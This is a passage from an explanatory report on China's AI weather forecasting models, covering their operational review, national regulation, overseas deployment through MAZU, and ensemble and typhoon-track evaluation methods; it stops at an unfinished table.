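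Fengqing does the same job as Pangu or FuXi and has the fullest published results of the six. Its training includes a penalty for forecasts that fail to conserve energy. This partly makes up for a pure neural network's lack of physical constraints, but it discourages physically impossible forecasts without ruling them out. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *气象* (Meteorology), tested Fengqing on the weather of 2024 over China and its surroundings. Its Z500 forecasts stayed skilful for more than ten days. For temperature near the ground and about 1.5 km up, its errors were clearly smaller than the European physical model's, by up to 37.66%.

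Li and colleagues also report that Fengqing's threat score for rainstorms, at lead times of roughly four to seven days, was 43.53% higher than the European model's. The threat score is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If ten rainstorms occur and a model predicts three of them but also raises ten false alarms, it scores 3/20, or 0.15. An improvement of 43.53% would lift that to about 0.22, still with far more errors than hits. Fengqing was better than the European physical model on typhoon tracks but underestimated the storms' strength. Its later forecasts were not active enough, which suggests that they were too smooth, like Pangu's. Researchers from the institutions that built Fengqing wrote the paper. It mainly compares Fengqing with the European model, so it does not show whether Fengqing is better than Pangu or FuXi.

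Fengshun forecasts too far ahead for anyone to predict the weather on a particular day. Forecasts for a month ahead usually give the chance that a week or a month will be wetter or warmer than normal. GMT8 Press reports that Fengshun greatly improves forecasts beyond 15 days, but again gives no score. A score would be especially useful here because FengWu-W2S did poorly over coastal East Asia at a similar range. The CMA's accounts do not name Fengshun's outside partner. In *AI + Meteorology*, a CMA presentation at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Pan (2025) lists Tsinghua, Fudan and Huawei as sources of the research behind the first models. Fenglei and Fengqing came from Tsinghua, so Fudan's contribution was probably Fengshun.

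Fengyuan makes its own starting state from observations, so it does not need a conventional analysis every few hours. The CMA released it on 19 December 2025. WMO's *Meteorological AI science model "Fengyuan" of CMA released* (2025) describes it as a science model. Wang Yaqiang, who leads its development team, told China Daily (2025) that he wanted to extend it from the atmosphere to the oceans and other parts of the Earth system. He expected it to support operational forecasting only after "maturity tests", and gave no date.

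Fengyu models space weather, the effect of charged particles and magnetic fields from the Sun, which can disturb satellites, radio and navigation. It links three models in a chain, one for the stream of particles between the Sun and the Earth, one for the Earth's magnetic field and one for the electrically charged upper atmosphere. The National Center for Space Weather, which also provides warnings for international aviation, describes this design but gives no scores for it.

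Fenghe is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and does not compute the weather. A user types a question about a trip or a flood risk, and Fenghe obtains data from the China Meteorological Administration's (CMA's) other systems and writes an answer. Meteorological Technology International reported at the first release that Fenghe combines a general-purpose language model with extra training on weather. According to the CMA's *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (2026), Fenghe has on the order of a hundred billion parameters and learned from 50 million tokens, or pieces of words, of weather-service text. Developers train general language models on trillions of tokens, so nearly all of Fenghe's command of language must come from the general model underneath.

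The CMA has built an "evaluation laboratory" into Fenghe but has not included results in its announcements. The obvious risk is that the system gives a fluent but wrong answer, such as telling a driver that a road is safe when a flood warning is in force. Measuring that risk would require testing the system on real warnings and checking its answers against what forecasters had issued, because an average score for fluency or general knowledge would not show how often such errors occur.

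### From the laboratory to the forecast desk

The CMA puts new models through a trial before they enter regular service, because a model that does well on past weather may still be no use to forecasters. It has to run on time every day with incomplete real-time data, and forecasters need to learn where it tends to go wrong. In March 2025, for example, the CMA presented two models for the Shanghai area that were already in trial operation. Meteorological Technology International reported that both were due to begin official operation in that year's flood season, a few months later. One, Yushi, uses three-dimensional radar data to warn of severe storms 15 to 45 minutes earlier, by the CMA's figures. The other, Fuyao, updates every ten minutes and produces warnings for individual townships.

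The next stage is an operational review, in which experts question the developers and decide whether the system is ready. The ensemble version of Fengqing passed its review in October 2026. 赵 (2026), in *风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！*, reports that the ensemble's average forecast stayed skilful for 11.0 days on Z500 when tested on data from January 2025 to August 2026 that the developers had kept separate. That period is a good length for such a test because it covers two flood seasons, including the typhoons of 2026.

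The review was less independent than the test data. The experts came from eight organisations, four of which had built the system: the National Meteorological Center, the National Meteorological Information Centre, the Xiong'an institute and the computer maker Sugon. Some of them may have attended to answer questions rather than to judge, and people who know a system well can ask harder questions about it. Even so, the process is closer to an internal quality check than to an outside audit. Passing the review means only that the system is fit to enter service, not that forecasters use it.

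The date of a model's formal approval is a poor guide to when it began to influence forecasts. Fenghe passed its expert review on 9 September 2026, as IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in *全球首个千亿级参数气象服务垂域模型*. The public had already had access to it for over ten months. In July, People's Daily (2026) described it in *人工智能气象服务系统“风和”大语言模型发布* as supporting weather services across the country. The journal evaluation of Fengqing also came late, appearing in May 2026, at least a year after the model had entered use.

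At a news conference on 13 October 2026, Zhang Fanghua, chief forecaster at the National Meteorological Center, described the daily forecasting routine. According to China Daily's *AI-enhanced weather forecasting boosts disaster preparedness in China* (2026), satellites, radars and automatic ground stations first supply data on temperature, pressure, wind and rainfall. Supercomputers then apply the equations of atmospheric motion to these data. Finally, forecasters combine various tools with their own experience in what Zhang called a "joint diagnosis".

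The middle step of that account is ordinary NWP. Zhang did not give AI a separate step, so the AI models are presumably among the tools that forecasters compare at the end. Suppose Fengqing predicts that a typhoon will make landfall in Zhejiang with winds of 35 metres per second, while the European physical model predicts landfall in Fujian with winds of 45. A forecaster who knows both models' records might favour Fengqing's track and the European model's wind speed. Both models could also be wrong because the analysis misplaced the storm, and a new satellite image may show this before either model runs again.

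The Shanghai Typhoon Institute has built a hybrid model with a similar division of labour. Niu Zeyi, a researcher there, said at the same news conference that AI models are strongest at predicting the position and shape of the subtropical high, which steers the storm. The hybrid combines this strength with conventional prediction.

Local offices turn the national forecast into warnings for particular places. Cai Yiyou, of the weather bureau in Xiangcheng district in Fujian, said his office issues increasingly specific advice 12, 6 and 2 hours before severe weather, so that the government can choose which areas to protect and where to send rescue teams. Some of these offices are tiny, such as the observatory of Haibei, a prefecture on the Qinghai plateau, which has 12 staff. If they work 40 hours a week and someone must always be on duty, about three people are at work at any time. They can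 hardly compare half a dozen global models themselves, so they rely heavily on the national centre's judgement about which to trust.

### The plan to 2035

On 18 December 2025, the day before it released Fengyuan, the CMA published a strategy for "Earth system forecasting" from 2025 to 2035. It aims to treat the air, oceans, land, ice and living things as one connected system instead of forecasting the atmosphere largely by itself. For floods, the links with the soil and the sea would matter most, because wet ground sends more rain into rivers and a typhoon stirs up cold water that can weaken the storm.

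环球网's *中国气象局:到2035年建成自主可控、国际先进的地球系统预报体系* lists the strategy's eight tasks. Three are to improve physical models of the whole Earth system, develop AI models that cover both weather and climate, and combine the two kinds of model more closely. The rest cover computing and data, services, funding and organisation, staff, and international cooperation. The CMA wants to have a new generation of forecast models in operation within the first five years, along with a common framework for its AI models, which different teams have so far built in different ways.

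The plan combines AI with physical models rather than replacing them. Gong Jiandong, head of the CMA's centre for numerical prediction, said in *确定2035年目标!我国发布地球系统预报发展战略* (刘, 2025) that the two methods should form one system by 2035. It would include global models with a grid of about a kilometre and local ones with a grid of about a hundred metres. In *China targets world-class Earth system forecasting network by 2035* (Zhao, 2025), Bi Baogui, a deputy head of the CMA, also described the approach as a combination of AI and numerical prediction. The kilometre target is very ambitious. Going from a 9 km grid to a 1 km grid requires 81 times as many columns of air and about nine times as many time steps, so a physical model would need some 700 times as much computing.

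Much of the AI work involves the Xiong'an Institute of Meteorological Artificial Intelligence, in the new city that the government is building south of Beijing. The institute contributed to Fengyuan, Fenghe and the Fengqing ensemble, and has shared a laboratory with Fudan University since December 2025. GMT8 Press reports that the CMA intends to strengthen the institute and give it more data and computing power during the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, under the slogan "artificial intelligence plus meteorology". The slogan follows the "AI Plus" guidelines that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 for spreading AI through science, industry and public services.

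The CMA has been pressing its staff to move faster. Xinhua reported on 31 July 2026 that the CMA had held a meeting on numerical prediction and AI and wanted research to become more organised and systematic. Digital Watch's *Meteorological authorities in China embrace AI for next-gen climate risk prediction* lists the plans for that year, which included a trial of "imminent warnings" for dangers about to strike. Central organisation makes sense because the CMA has models with overlapping purposes from several universities and companies. But China's best-known AI weather models came from competing teams outside the weather service, each of which tried a different design.

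### Who may publish a forecast

Huawei can compute a typhoon's track in seconds, but it may not issue public typhoon warnings in China. Article 22 of the Meteorology Law, which Pan quotes, allows only weather stations under the meteorological authorities to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings. News media may pass on only the latest forecasts from the local official station. They must name the station and the time of issue and may not change the content, as officials in the city of Xinyang explained in notes to a draft local standard for weather services. In the same notes, the officials complain of social media accounts that publish unverified forecasts to attract attention.

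These limits are older than AI weather models. In April 2025 the CMA and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued further rules specifically for AI weather services, which came into force on 1 June. According to the CMA's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025), no other member of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, had made such rules before. The CMA guides and supervises the use of AI in weather services nationally, and the internet regulator handles matters within its own powers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted order No. 45 on Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Service* (2025).

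A company that provides AI weather services must do the following, according to Pan:

- register with the weather authority of its province;
- obtain its weather data legally, with labels showing the source and any limits on use;
- file its algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments where national rules require them;
- label forecasts and other products that AI has generated;
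- use official forecasts and warnings when it distributes them to the public.

MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025) reports that the rules include a formal channel for complaints. Oversight depends on risk, so a company that forecasts disasters faces stricter checks than one that makes a weather app for tourists. To support developers, the weather authorities are to build a shared database, provide computing power and run trial applications. Liu's *Measures for AI meteorological application services of China promulgated* (2025) also describes a provision for cooperation with other countries on standards.

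Pan defends the restrictions with what he calls the "single-voice principle". He argues that AI lets many organisations produce forecasts cheaply, so people may receive contradictory or exaggerated warnings for which nobody is accountable. This argument is strong in the case of evacuations. If the official forecast puts a typhoon's landfall in one county and a popular app puts it in the next, some people will choose the forecast that lets them stay at home. Private AI models also depend on observations and analyses that public weather services pay for, so those services have some claim to set terms for their use.

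The rules weaken outside scrutiny because the CMA develops its own models, reviews them, supervises other providers and controls which forecasts reach the public. If a private model predicted a flood that the official forecast missed, its owner could alert the CMA or a paying customer, but not the public. The rules would do less harm if the CMA regularly published scores for its own and private models side by side, so that forecasters and companies could see which had been right. This would be compatible with the single-voice principle, since scores published a month later could not confuse anyone during an evacuation.

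### MAZU: a warning system for export

The CMA also offers its models abroad. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it launched MAZU, a package of forecasting and warning tools that shares its name with a Chinese sea goddess. China presents MAZU as a contribution to Early Warnings for All, a United Nations initiative to protect everyone on Earth with a warning system.

MAZU has several parts. Its core combines Fengqing, Fengshun and other AI models with global observations from the Fengyun satellites and reaches users through the cloud, Zhu Xiaoxiang of the CMA's public service centre said in 人民網日本語版's *中国の気象AIが新たなスピードを実現* (2026). An international version of Fenghe answers questions in Chinese and English. The Shanghai weather service supplies a separate program that warns cities of several kinds of hazard. In July 2026 the CMA added what it calls a satellite AI box, hardware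 and software that receive satellite data and run forecasts inside the user's own country, according to China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026).

A trained AI model makes such a package affordable. Wang Yaqiang told the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online that NWP requires long scientific experience and a great deal of computing, while a trained AI model runs on one computer with a powerful graphics processor and needs only simple extra training for local conditions. The speeds of Pangu and FengWu support his point about computing. The supplier pays for the initial training once, so each new country adds little to the cost.

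Adapting a model to everyday weather may well be simple, but adapting it to a flood that the local record barely contains is still a research problem. Extreme events are rare, and countries with weak weather services often have short records of them. In July 2026 China and Thailand announced a joint laboratory that is meant to work on forecasts of typhoons, heavy rain, heat and drought several weeks ahead. People's Daily names adapting models to places with few recorded disasters as one of two bottlenecks the laboratory has to overcome.

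A cheap model also doesn't reduce the cost of maintaining rain gauges, training forecasters or getting a warning to a village without electricity. In Mongolia, which received the system in July 2025, engineers are adjusting it to track grazing conditions and alert nomadic herders before extreme winter cold, according to Wang (2026), in *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally*. This work requires local knowledge of where herders are and what they can do with a day's notice.

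### Where MAZU runs

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026) gives three counts of MAZU's use. Seven countries have deployed it: Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti. More than 40 have tried its services through the cloud, and 35 countries and regions use the program for cities. At the conference in July 2026, China promised to support MAZU in 30 countries over the next five years. That is at most six a year, slightly fewer than in the first year, so installing it in that many countries looks realistic.

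The systems described as "deployed" are at different stages. *Tech fuels global weather governance* (Zhao, 2025) lists Djibouti among the countries that had adopted the system by October 2025, while Wang dates its completion there to late 2025. In June 2026, Nigeria, which is not among the seven, was testing a cloud version for river and coastal floods.

Djibouti's new version, which should enter service by the end of 2026, best shows what a country receives. It forecasts three days ahead, updates every six hours and has a 3 km grid, compared with 9 km in the old version. Djibouti covers about 23,000 square kilometres, so the finer grid divides the country into about 2,600 boxes instead of nearly 290. A sudden flood in one dry valley could fall within a single box of the old grid. The package also includes weather sensors, warning terminals and a program that forecasts conditions at the port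 of Doraleh's anchorages, shipping channels and cranes, so that managers can stop work before a sandstorm. However, the detail a finer grid adds may be wrong, and with few local observations the model can forecast a storm in the wrong valley.

There is no independent evidence of MAZU's accuracy. Bland's *China's extreme weather AI tools can help countries adapt* welcomes the system as help that China gives vulnerable countries without being obliged to under the UN climate process, but it discusses MAZU's purpose and does not test its forecasts. The suppliers give figures for countries, users and kilometres. An evaluation would have to measure how many floods the system warned of, how many it missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how much earlier its warnings came than those the country had before.

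Indirect evidence suggests the benefit could be large in some places. FuXi Weather did far better than the European model in central Africa. If Fengqing has a similar advantage there, MAZU would help most where weather stations are scarce. But the published tests of Fengqing cover China and its surroundings, which have some of the densest observations in the world, so its accuracy over Ethiopia or the Solomon Islands is still unknown.

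### Help and dependence

Chen Zhenlin, the head of the CMA, told Zhao that the system could help close a "technology divide". Even a mediocre three-day flood forecast could save lives in a country that has no useful one. Without the system, most of these countries would use forecasts from Europe, the United States or Japan rather than a model of their own, so they already depend on foreign suppliers.

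MAZU could deepen that dependence because it supplies more of the forecasting and warning chain. A weather service that downloads a European forecast still decides for itself when to issue a warning, but one that gets its satellite data, forecasts, warning software and terminals from the same supplier has little else to check them against. It would also rely on that supplier for repairs and upgrades. The Shanghai unit that delivers and installs the city program and trains its users has about 50 members for the 35 countries and regions.

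China takes this kind of risk to itself seriously. Its strategy calls for a forecasting system under Chinese control by 2035, and the CMA stresses that its first AI models use domestic data.

Some features of MAZU reduce the danger. Xu Chen, of the Shanghai weather service, told Wang that the city program runs on local machines and that the supplier cannot see the data that users upload. This is the supplier's own assurance, but a buyer's engineers could check it by monitoring what the machines send out. The CMA has also put Fenghe's complete trained parameters on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 高 (2026), in *中国气象局发布“风和”模型 启动全球开源计划*, so a country could keep running its copy even if relations with China broke down. Fengqing matters more for warnings, but a copy of it would be of little use without a new analysis of the atmosphere every day.

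The laboratory with Thailand goes further, bringing together a Chinese and a Thai director and more than 40 specialists from both countries, so Thai scientists should learn to build and test such models as well as run them. Countries with fewer specialists can still compare several models before issuing a warning, as forecasters in Beijing do. If Djibouti recorded MAZU's forecasts alongside the European ones for two rainy seasons, it would have better evidence of the system's accuracy than any published so far.

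## Forecasting the uncertainty: ensembles of AI forecasts

In late July 2023, AI weather models gave very different forecasts for Typhoon Khanun. *Kunyu* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model of that name, compares single forecasts started at 12-hour intervals from 30 July. In one set, Pangu predicted that the storm would turn away near the Chinese coast, while Google's GraphCast predicted that it would nearly stall offshore and then make landfall. In the runs started 12 hours later, Pangu predicted a path with two turns, as Khanun actually took, and GraphCast predicted that the storm would die out south of Japan. An official who saw only one of these forecasts could not have known how easily it might change.

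Officials have to order an evacuation before anyone knows where the storm will land. Suppose the evacuation costs C and prevents a loss L if the storm comes. On average it is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

where p is the chance that the storm comes. If the loss is ten times the cost, officials should evacuate at any chance above 10%. A single forecast that puts the landfall 150 km away gives them no value for p. If 8 of the 50 runs, or members, of an ensemble bring the storm to their district, they can put p at 16% and evacuate, even though the storm will probably miss.

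A small ensemble can easily miss an unlikely outcome. If a tropical cyclone has a 3% chance of taking a certain path, and each of 50 ensemble members has the same chance of showing it, the probability that none does is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 1,000 members, the number Google uses for tropical cyclones, at least one would almost certainly show that path.

Developers make AI ensembles in two main ways. They can make small changes, called perturbations, to the starting state of an existing network, such as Pangu or FuXi. Or they can train a network, such as Google's GenCast, that also takes random numbers as input, so that it gives a different forecast each time it runs from the same state. FuXi-ENS, a model related to FuXi, learns which perturbations to make and adjusts them as the forecast weather changes. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (2025)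 tests it on 90 tropical cyclones from 2018.

### Two tests of a good ensemble

If an ensemble gives a 16% chance of a hit and the storm misses, nobody can tell from that one storm whether 16% was right. Forecasters therefore score ensembles over many cases.

One test compares an ensemble's spread with its error. The spread is the typical distance of the members from their average:

spread = √[ (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

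where N is the number of members, xᵢ is the forecast of member i and x̄ is the average. In a good ensemble the real storm behaves like one more member, so over many cases it should lie about as far from the average as the members do. If the spread at three days is 100 km but the average position is typically wrong by 200 km, the ensemble is overconfident. A good match over many storms can still hide too little spread for the difficult ones and too much for the easy ones.

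The other test is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes account of both accuracy and spread:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are members drawn at random, and E means the average over all draws. The first term is the members' average error. The second lowers the score more when the members differ more from each other. A lower score is better.

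Suppose three members put a typhoon's landfall 100, 200 and 300 km up the coast from a port, and it actually lands at 150 km. The members are wrong by 50, 50 and 150 km, an average of 83.3. There are nine ways to draw two members, counting those that draw the same one twice. Three of these give a difference of 0, four a difference of 100 and two a difference of 200, so the average is 88.9. The score is

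CRPS = 83.3 − ½ × 88.9 = 38.9 km

If all three members had predicted 200 km, their average error would have been 50 and the differences between them zero, giving a worse score of 50. But if the typhoon had landed at exactly 200 km, those three identical forecasts would have scored a perfect 0, while the more varied ensemble would have scored 22.2. Spread therefore improves the score only when the outcome is uncertain. For a single forecast, the CRPS equals the size of the error, so forecasters can compare single forecasts and ensembles on the same scale.

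The CRPS is also useful for training because, unlike squared error, it does not reward blurring. If a typhoon could be in either of two places, the ensemble scores better when half the members have a deep low in one place and half in the other than when every member blurs the two. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble that ECMWF trained this way.

### Do small errors grow as they should?

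An ensemble's probabilities depend on how fast small differences between its starting states grow. In physical models, the smallest errors grow fastest, first in thunderstorms and then in larger weather systems. Because of this, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, each further reduction in the starting error adds less lead time.

AI weather models mostly fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each of Pangu's four networks separately, from initial states with perturbations of different sizes. In the 24-hour network, small perturbations grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour network they grew much faster, and the smallest grew fastest, nearly as in a physical model. But the 1-hour network's Z500 forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for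 the 24-hour network.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both results to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different parts of the data. The network trained on the least detail, only the slow variables at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than the network trained on everything. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. An AI weather model apparently learns the average effect of thunderstorms on large-scale weather without the rapid error growth that comes from simulating them.

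This improves single forecasts but could make ensembles overconfident. How much it matters depends on the size of the starting errors. Real analyses have fairly large errors, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that perturbations of that size grow at similar rates in AI and physical models.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found much the same in models built to produce ensembles. They compared 50-member forecasts from four such models with ECMWF's physical ensemble. In weather patterns about 4,000 km across or larger, which matter most for a typhoon's track, the spread in the AI models had reached the level of ECMWF's by about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. At about 400 km, three of the models had a realistic spread from the start. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with a neural network, started with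 less than a tenth of ECMWF's spread and never caught up. All the forecasts started on the same day, 26 June 2021, so other weather might give different results.

There is also evidence from typhoons. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, the Fudan University study, used FuXi to look for the perturbations that would most change five-day forecasts of 12 typhoons. The researchers then put the same perturbations into WRF, a physical model with a 15 km grid. In both models, these perturbations grew faster than random ones and ones taken from the differences between successive forecasts. FuXi had therefore learned something real about which errors most harm a forecast. Because AI models still have trouble with moisture, the study changed only wind and temperature, so it is weaker evidence for errors that begin in a typhoon's rain.

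Researchers still disagree about whether AI models have a butterfly effect. In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Leung (2026) reports that small perturbations can change Pangu's forecasts of Khanun under certain conditions. Some researchers also object that a model with no butterfly effect should be able to forecast indefinitely far ahead, which no model can do. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that small changes affect AI forecasts and dispute only that the smallest ones grow fastest.

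### When a typhoon has two possible paths

The European physical ensemble also got Khanun's track wrong at first. Up to 29 July, every member forecast that the storm would reach China, with little spread between them. China prepared for a landfall, while mainland Japan did not. On 30 July, some members began to show Khanun turning towards Japan, as it later did. In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) report that AI ensembles, including Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3, have this problem too.

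Zou and colleagues looked for such splits among 1,179 storms in the Northern Hemisphere from 2011 to 2025, and found 61 in which the ensemble clearly divided into separate paths. To explain the splits, they removed each storm's own winds and averaged the remaining wind over the storm's depth to get the wind that steers it. They then placed imaginary storms across the map and let this wind carry them for several days. In some places, neighbouring storms went in quite different directions. Zou and colleagues call the line between them a "fate boundary".

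Near Khanun, imaginary storms that began 50 km apart on either side of such a boundary were about 1,000 km apart five days later, with one group in China and the other on its way to Japan. The distance between them doubled about every 28 hours. Errors in large weather systems typically double every two days, which would have left the storms less than 300 km apart.

All 61 storms had a boundary nearby, usually within 200 km. For Khanun, the method also worked on forecasts available at the time. It showed the path to Japan using ECMWF's single forecast of 27 July, three days before any ensemble member took it. Zou and colleagues suggest that forecasters compute these boundaries routinely and start some ensemble members on each side. But they chose the 61 storms because their tracks had split, so the results do not show how often a boundary would raise a false alarm.

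### FuXi-CNOPs: searching for the errors that matter most

FuXi-CNOPs is another way of choosing ensemble members deliberately. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Atmospheric Physics and Fudan University, among others, built it around FuXi. *A Synergistic Approach* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in Atmospheric Sciences*) describes the method. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) is the change to the starting state, out of all changes up to a fixed size, that alters the forecast most.

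The search starts from an ordinary FuXi forecast, called the control. The program adds a perturbation to the starting winds and temperatures, at all 13 levels and anywhere on the globe. The perturbation's size, a measure that combines the wind and temperature changes, may not exceed 0.21 joules per kilogram. Spread evenly over the globe, a perturbation of that size would change the wind by about half a metre per second, or the temperature by about a quarter of a degree. Most of it ends up near the typhoon, where the changes can be much larger.

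FuXi then runs for 12 hours with and without the perturbation. The program measures how much the winds differ in an area around the typhoon's track:

J = average of (u′² + v′²)

where u′ and v′ are the differences in the eastward and northward wind. To make J larger, the program uses the same technique that trains a neural network, except that the parameters stay fixed and it works out how each number in the starting state affects J. It changes the perturbation in the direction that increases J, keeps it within the size limit and repeats the process. A conventional model needs specially written software for this step, but AI models have it built in.

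Repeating the search from scratch could give nearly the same perturbation again, so each CNOP after the first, up to the 15th, is the fastest-growing perturbation that is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Two perturbations are orthogonal if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

The program adds each of the 15 perturbations to the control's starting state to make one member and subtracts it to make another, which gives 31 members including the control. For Typhoon Chanthu in September 2021, the leading perturbations were concentrated in the storm's spiral rainbands, near the edge of the subtropical high. This makes physical sense because a small change there can alter how the high steers the storm.

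The 12-hour search may still miss some important errors. The Fudan study, which searched over five days, found that weather far from the typhoon mattered more for long forecasts. An error that starts far away may take days to reach the storm, so a 12-hour search would give it little weight.

#### The test on 62 storms

Li and colleagues made 91 forecasts of 62 storms from 2018 to 2023, none of which were in FuXi's training data. Of these storms, 35 were in the western North Pacific and 27 in the North Atlantic. The team compared the results with ECMWF's 51-member physical ensemble.

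To imitate real conditions, the researchers started FuXi from a 12-hour forecast based on ERA5 rather than from ERA5 itself. This is a fairer test than most in the early papers on AI models, though a forecaster on duty could not have made that 12-hour forecast in time either.

| Measure | Result for FuXi-CNOPs compared with ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|
| Track error, first 12 hours | About the same |
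| Track error, 24 to 120 hours | Lower, by up to 32.33% |
| CRPS for the track, 24 to 120 hours | Lower, by up to 29.2% |
| Accuracy of the chance that a storm will strike a place | About the same |
| Telling places that are hit from those that are not | Slightly worse |

The track errors are measured from the average position of all ensemble members. Both percentages are the largest improvement at any lead time, so the typical improvement was smaller. A 32.33% cut would reduce a European error of 300 km to about 203 km. The differences are statistically significant only from 36 hours onwards, and at some of those lead times only by a lenient standard. This is probably why the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Develop AI-physical Ensemble Forecast System to Improve Typhoon Track Forecasts* (2026) describes the two systems as equally accurate at 24 hours.

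The European ensemble tended to move storms too slowly and too far to the left of their actual track. FuXi-CNOPs had almost no such bias on average. This improvement may come from FuXi itself rather than the CNOPs. If FuXi's control forecast was already better than the European one, the average of almost any FuXi ensemble would have been better too. A comparison with FuXi members that start from random perturbations would show how much the CNOPs contribute.

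FuXi-CNOPs had no advantage in the last two rows of the table, which matter most for evacuations. Li and colleagues think FuXi's smooth forecasts blur the difference between places at high and low risk. They also found that the spread became too small at long lead times, so the ensemble underestimates the uncertainty in the track when it is greatest.

Using 31 members instead of 51 saves computing, as Xinhua says, but only a little, because a FuXi run needs far less computing than a run of the physical model. The search for the 15 perturbations also takes computing time, and the program must repeat it for every forecast. However, developers don't need to retrain FuXi, as they would to turn it into a model like GenCast.

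#### What the method leaves out

FuXi-CNOPs changes only the starting state. All 31 members use the same network, so if FuXi tends to weaken the subtropical high too soon, every member's track will probably turn north too early. The ensemble could then have a small spread and a large error. ECMWF also makes random changes to its model's physical formulas during each run, to allow for errors in the model itself. Li and colleagues propose adding similar perturbations to FuXi during the forecast, which might also correct the lack of spread at long lead times.

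### The Fengqing ensemble

The CMA's Fengqing ensemble, which passed its operational review in October 2026, covers all kinds of weather worldwide. IT之家 reports that it combines a transformer with physical constraints and produces a forecast within minutes. On 17 October the National Supercomputing Internet, a computing network that helped develop Fengqing, announced that the ensemble was in operation, according to 东方财富网's *“风清”人工智能全球短中期集合天气预报系统V1.0投入运行* (2026).

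In the test on January 2025 to August 2026, the ensemble's Z500 forecasts were skilful for 11.0 days. Fengqing's single forecast was skilful for more than ten days in 2024, so the ensemble seems to add at most about a day, and the smoothing from averaging could account for all of that gain. The 11.0-day figure also does not measure whether the ensemble's percentages are right.

赵 reports that Fengqing did well on both the CRPS and the ratio of spread to error, and that "some" measures were better than those of ECMWF's physical ensemble and of AIFS-CRPS, but does not identify them. IT之家, citing the Hong Kong newspaper Wen Wei Po, lists the accuracy of the probabilities and the control of spread among the measures on which Fengqing beat ECMWF's latest AI ensemble. These are probably the CRPS and the ratio of spread to error. 东方财富网 reports that Fengqing's overall performance was better.

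None of the three gives a figure for either score or says at which lead times Fengqing was ahead. 赵's wording is the most cautious, so it is the safest to rely on. A lower CRPS than AIFS-CRPS would be impressive, because ECMWF trained that model specifically to minimise this score. The announcements promise better probability forecasts for typhoon tracks and heavy rain but give no scores.

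## How well AI models forecast typhoon tracks and strength

AI weather models forecast a typhoon's track about as well as the best physical models, and better than many physical models at three to five days ahead. But they greatly underestimate the strength of strong typhoons unless developers correct the output. Tests on the 2024 and 2025 typhoon seasons both showed this pattern.

### Finding the storm in the maps

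Pangu, FengWu and FuXi produce maps of pressure, wind and other quantities, and a separate program called a tracker finds the typhoon in them. The simplest kind starts at the storm's known position, looks for the lowest sea-level pressure nearby on the next map, six hours later, and repeats the search from there. The CMA tracks storms in Fengqing's output by their lowest pressure, according to the *Activity Report 2025* (2025) of the Typhoon Committee, through which the region's weather services cooperate. The Shanghai weather service also checks how fast the air is rotating and whether the storm has the right vertical structure. These checks help with weak storms, which may have several points of low pressure close together.

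Trackers usually also read a typhoon's strength from the forecast maps, as the highest wind near the centre or the lowest pressure. On a grid with points 28 km apart, a tracker that picks the grid point with the lowest pressure can misplace the centre by up to 20 km even if the forecast is perfect. The choice of tracker may also explain why, in the Typhoon Committee's tests, the same AI network started from the same analysis gave substantially different typhoon forecasts at different weather services.

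### Too early, or too far south

Some time after a storm, an agency goes back over all the observations and settles on its path and strength, known as the best track. The track error is the distance between the forecast centre and the best-track centre at the same moment. It has two parts:

along-track error = e × cos θ

cross-track error = e × sin θ

Here e is the track error and θ is the angle between the storm's direction of travel and the line from its actual centre to its forecast centre. A positive along-track error means the forecast storm is too far ahead, and a positive cross-track error means it is too far to the right.

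Suppose a typhoon is heading due west at 20 km/h towards a coast that runs north–south, and the forecast puts its centre 80 km too far west and 60 km too far south. The track error is √(80² + 60²) = 100 km. The along-track error is +80 km, so the forecast landfall is four hours early. The cross-track error is −60 km, so the forecast landfall is 60 km too far south.

A sideways error in the forecast track moves the landfall farther along the coast when the storm meets it at a shallow angle. At 30 degrees, an error of 60 km moves the landfall 60 / sin 30° = 120 km along the coast and changes its time by about five hours, even if the forecast speed is right.

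### The 2025 season

The Shanghai Typhoon Institute, which belongs to the CMA, checked a full season of forecasts for the western North Pacific, and Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) published the results in the journal *Tropical Cyclone Research and Review*. The 2025 season was very active, with 27 named storms. The study covers five official forecasting agencies, eight physical models, six AI models and five ensembles, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours. The institute's figures for the two kinds of single-forecast model are:

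| Average error | Physical models | AI models |
|---|---|---|
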